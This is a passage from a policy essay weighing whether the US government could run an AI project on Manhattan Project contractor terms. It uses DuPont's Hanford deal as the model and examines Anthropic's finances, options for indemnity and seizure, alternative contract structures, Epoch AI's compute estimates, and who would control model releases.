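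During the war, security officers read companies' stock registration statements to make sure they didn't reveal the bomb. Anthropic's registration statement is about 400 pages long, with more than 90 pages on risks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). It also discloses how much the company has promised to spend on computing. A very large secret contract would be hard to keep out of accounts that investors read this closely.

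Chessen and Martell think secrecy would fail because knowledge of the methods behind current AI models has spread around the world since 2017, which they consider irreversible. In their view, trying to restrict it would slow American researchers without stopping foreign ones. They also expect a secret military project to make the public distrust AI. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost the public's trust because people associated it with bombs and feared radiation. The example gives their view some support, although nuclear power has also suffered from high construction costs, which have nothing to do with secrecy.

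Poneman is more optimistic. The Energy Department and its predecessors have protected nuclear secrets for nearly 80 years, and he calls its security methods "deeply woven into DOE contractor culture." He helped run the department and may overrate it, but a company starting from nothing would take years to build similar habits.

Poneman and the critics, Chessen and Martell, disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly discussing different secrets. The critics object to hiding the program and its science, while Poneman wants to protect particular information. Today it is public knowledge that Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, but the designs are secret. A government AI site could similarly publish its budget, contract and safety rules, and keep only its model weights and some training methods secret.

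Congress could then check ordinary costs, which Engel could not do in 1945. It would still have trouble judging whether a training run was worth its price, because the details might be classified. To judge that, it would need its own experts with security clearances.

### DuPont's terms for Anthropic

At Hanford, DuPont gave up a fee of perhaps $24 million in exchange for protection for the whole company. This was a good bargain because its other businesses were worth far more than the fee.

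Suppose the government offered Anthropic the same terms. It would repay all the company's costs, pay it a fee of one dollar, take all rights to its inventions and cover all losses from the work. Because the government would then own the product, Anthropic would stop selling to the public.

On current earnings, the arrangement would hardly hurt Anthropic's owners. The Straits Times reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from non-cash accounting charges.) If the government had repaid only the company's operating costs that quarter, the owners would have been $567 million better off.

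The owners would be giving up future profits. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) bases its figure on the $83 that investors paid per share, while *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) uses a lower one. A reasonable middle estimate is $1.4 trillion. Investors may be too hopeful, and some already worry about an AI bubble, but the owners would bargain from this price. A permanent contract on DuPont's terms would destroy nearly all of that value.

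A temporary contract would cost the owners less. If it lasted three years, the business then resumed unchanged, and investors wanted a return of 10 percent a year, every future dollar of profit would arrive three years late and be worth 1/1.1³, or about 75 cents. The owners would lose a quarter of the company's value, or about $350 billion. The true loss would probably be larger, because some customers who went to rivals in the meantime would not come back.

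Even the smaller loss is about 15,000 times the fee DuPont gave up, and inflation explains only a small part of the difference. DuPont kept its main business while it ran Hanford, but this contract would take Anthropic's whole business.

The government would pay a great deal too. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's operating costs are about $70 billion a year. It has also promised to spend about $900 billion in the coming years, nearly all of it on computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. Cirrone and Chu describe the biggest deals as non-cancelable. DuPont brought no such debts to Hanford, but Anthropic could not give up its customers unless the government took over its operating costs and spending commitments.

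The ban on patents would also need rewriting, because an AI company's most valuable property is its weights, code and unpublished training methods. A clause that covered only patents could let the company keep almost all of its valuable property.

### What indemnity is worth to shareholders

The remaining part of the bargain is the promise to cover losses, which DuPont wanted most. Anthropic has an obvious use for such indemnity. It tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

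But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Under a permanent contract, they would give up $1.4 trillion for protection against an accident that could cost them no more than that.

Under the three-year contract, indemnity would offset the $350 billion loss only if the owners thought there was about a one-in-four chance that claims would otherwise bankrupt the company in those three years. Few people who believed that would have paid $83 a share. Indemnity also wouldn't help with the worst risk that Anthropic describes, because nobody would survive to make a claim. Congress would have to authorize any open-ended promise, or the company might be unable to enforce it, as nearly happened to DuPont over Morgantown.

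Indemnity could replace profit for DuPont because the possible loss was much larger than the profit. This reason doesn't apply to the owners of an AI company that gives up its whole business, because their possible loss is not much larger than the profit they would forgo.

### If the owners refused

Anthropic's structure might make it more willing than an ordinary company to accept an unfavorable deal for the public's benefit. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters through a single share.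 The special shares that give the trust and the founders these powers carry no right to profits.

A small group of people could therefore commit the company, as about nine executives did at DuPont. But their duty to balance interests would not let them ignore those of stockholders, and stockholders who stood to lose hundreds of billions of dollars would certainly sue.

The government might also seize control of an AI company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines that it takes only the special shares held by the trust and the founders, which together control the company. The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes. Porcaro suggests that a court might set the price well below the value of the whole company, because these shares have no claim on profits. The price would probably not be zero, since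 control is worth something.

Porcaro considers this unlikely to happen soon and calls the legal approach novel. It would also be almost the reverse of a GOCO plant, since the government would manage the company while private investors kept the right to its profits. The main weakness is that the government would not gain the staff. Porcaro notes that engineers could flee, and the precedent at Los Alamos, where physicists refused to join a military laboratory, suggests he is right.

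*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) proposes taking over the AI companies and giving their owners "$20 and bus fare." DuPont received only a dollar, but it agreed to that fee and kept the rest of its business. The Constitution would also make it very hard to pay Anthropic's owners so little.

### Changing the terms

The offer might become acceptable if the government changed one of its terms. The table compares three versions.

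| Change to DuPont's terms | What the owners give up | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| A fee of 7 percent | Nearly all the company's future profits, in return for about $5 billion a year | The company's whole output |
| A government-owned computing site, with the company's own business left alone | Some of its best staff and some control over its methods | Computers and weights of its own |
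| A separate secure unit inside the company | Some staff and computing time | Work done to order, but no plant |

Even a real fee would fall far short of the return owners might want. At 7 percent, the general wartime limit, the fee on annual costs of $70 billion would be about $5 billion. Owners who want a 10 percent return on $1.4 trillion would need $140 billion a year, twice the company's costs.

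A government-owned site changes much more. The company would keep its models and customers and run the site as Carbide ran K-25. The government would own the computers there and any weights the company trained on them. The company's owners would lose only the value of the staff and attention diverted from its own products, rather than hundreds of billions of dollars. Indemnity would then protect a valuable company from the dangers of a side job, as it did for DuPont. An ordinary fee might also be enough.

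Dividing the knowledge between the company and the government would be the hard part. Engineers would bring the company's methods to the site and return with new ones that the government had paid for. The Manhattan District handled this by letting many contractors keep licenses for uses outside the atomic field. That boundary would be less clear for AI, because the same method can improve both a weapons model and an office assistant.

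The equipment would also age quickly. Poneman notes that the Energy Department traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD had announced plans to release new AI chips every year. A government that bought its computers would have to keep replacing them. It could avoid this by leasing, but would lose some of the security of ownership.

A secure unit inside the company would be the quickest to set up. Staff with security clearances would work for the government on the company's own computers, behind locked doors. But the government could not change operators without losing the facility, whereas it kept Hanford when DuPont left. If the unit shared buildings, chips and managers with a commercial business, cost-plus payment would also give the company a reason to charge as much of the shared costs as possible to the government. DuPont's overhead charges needed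 outside auditors even though Hanford was far from its other plants.

The government-owned site is the best of the three if the government wants a model it fully controls. The secure unit is better if the government only needs occasional secret work, such as testing a model on classified problems.

### How large a government site could be

In July 2025 Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the growth of AI, published an estimate of what a national AI project could build. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's computing power, and spend as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in 2025, and Apollo at 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion.

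They calculated the computing power in two ways. Spending $244 billion a year for three years on steadily improving chips would allow a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Pooling all the AI chips that Nvidia was likely to sell in the United States would give the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a leading AI chip of the time, and allow a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model when they wrote.

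They expected such a run to need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average of 5.7. They thought this was possible, because energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use emergency powers to direct it to the project. They concluded that a national project could speed up the growth of training runs by about two years, with roughly one of those years coming from pooling the chips alone.

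Berg and Ho did not predict that the government would do this, and so far it has not. No agency has pooled the companies' chips, and federal agencies have committed about $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, compared with the $122 billion a year that the Manhattan Project would cost today at its peak. Private companies have supplied the money instead, and Anthropic alone has committed to spend an average of more than $100 billion a year on computing up to the end of 2030. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is rough, because Anthropic will use much of this computing to serve customers rather than train models.

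This private spending weakens the case for a national project, since the government no longer has to supply money that private investors will not. In 1942 no investor would have paid for Hanford. The spending also makes a national project harder to build, because companies have already reserved much of the computing power it would need. Berg and Ho admitted they had not accounted for how much a national project would raise chip prices. The government could take over the companies' orders, but it would then have to compensate them or defend its use of emergency powers in court.

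A national project could still put all the chips into a single training run, which private spending does not do. For people who think AI is already advancing too fast to control, a two-year acceleration is a reason not to start such a project.

### Apollo, and the power to release a model

Chessen and Martell would instead copy the Apollo moon program, which was public, civilian and open, and produced technology that companies could use. Their version would pay for research that companies neglect, teach people and small businesses to use AI, collect data, expand the power supply and support safety work. They also think a peaceful scientific program is less likely to start a military race with China, which they believe could build data centers and power plants faster than the United States.

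Their argument is strong against a secret crash program but weaker against the GOCO arrangement, which does not have to be secret or military. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's open science laboratories today. Companies also helped build the lunar module under close government planning. Planners of an Apollo program for AI would still have to decide who owned and who ran the computers, and a government-owned site with a private operator would be one reasonable answer.

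Laye prefers the model of Operation Warp Speed, in which the American government worked with private companies to develop Covid-19 vaccines. For AI, he wants the government to set goals and tests, coordinate computing power, fund a few ambitious projects and protect the laboratories from spies, while companies do most of the research. This suits an industry that already has customers and capital. But he overstates the findings of the 2025 forecasting workshop when he writes in the Washington Examiner that it "confirmed" that a second Manhattan Project was not feasible. The workshop's participants gave a government-led project a 34 percent chance.

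The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison misleads policymakers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, but Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. She notes that a nuclear weapon does harm when a president orders its use, while a released model can do harm when any of its users misuses it. DuPont never had to decide on a public release, which may be the most dangerous decision an AI company makes.

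She does find one part of the comparison useful. American presidents can order a nuclear launch on their own authority, and the heads of AI companies can release models that might eventually harm millions of people. Many Americans dislike one person having that much power in either case. Some members of Congress have proposed laws to stop a president from using nuclear weapons first without anyone else's agreement.

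A GOCO arrangement would take the decision to release a model away from the company's chief executive, which is an advantage over the present system. But it would give that decision to the government, and perhaps in practice to the President. Chessen and Martell object to centralized AI development because it concentrates power in a few hands. During the war, Groves made most of the large decisions with little outside scrutiny, and Congress accepted this because it expected the war to end. A permanent AI project would need a stronger check, such as the expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.
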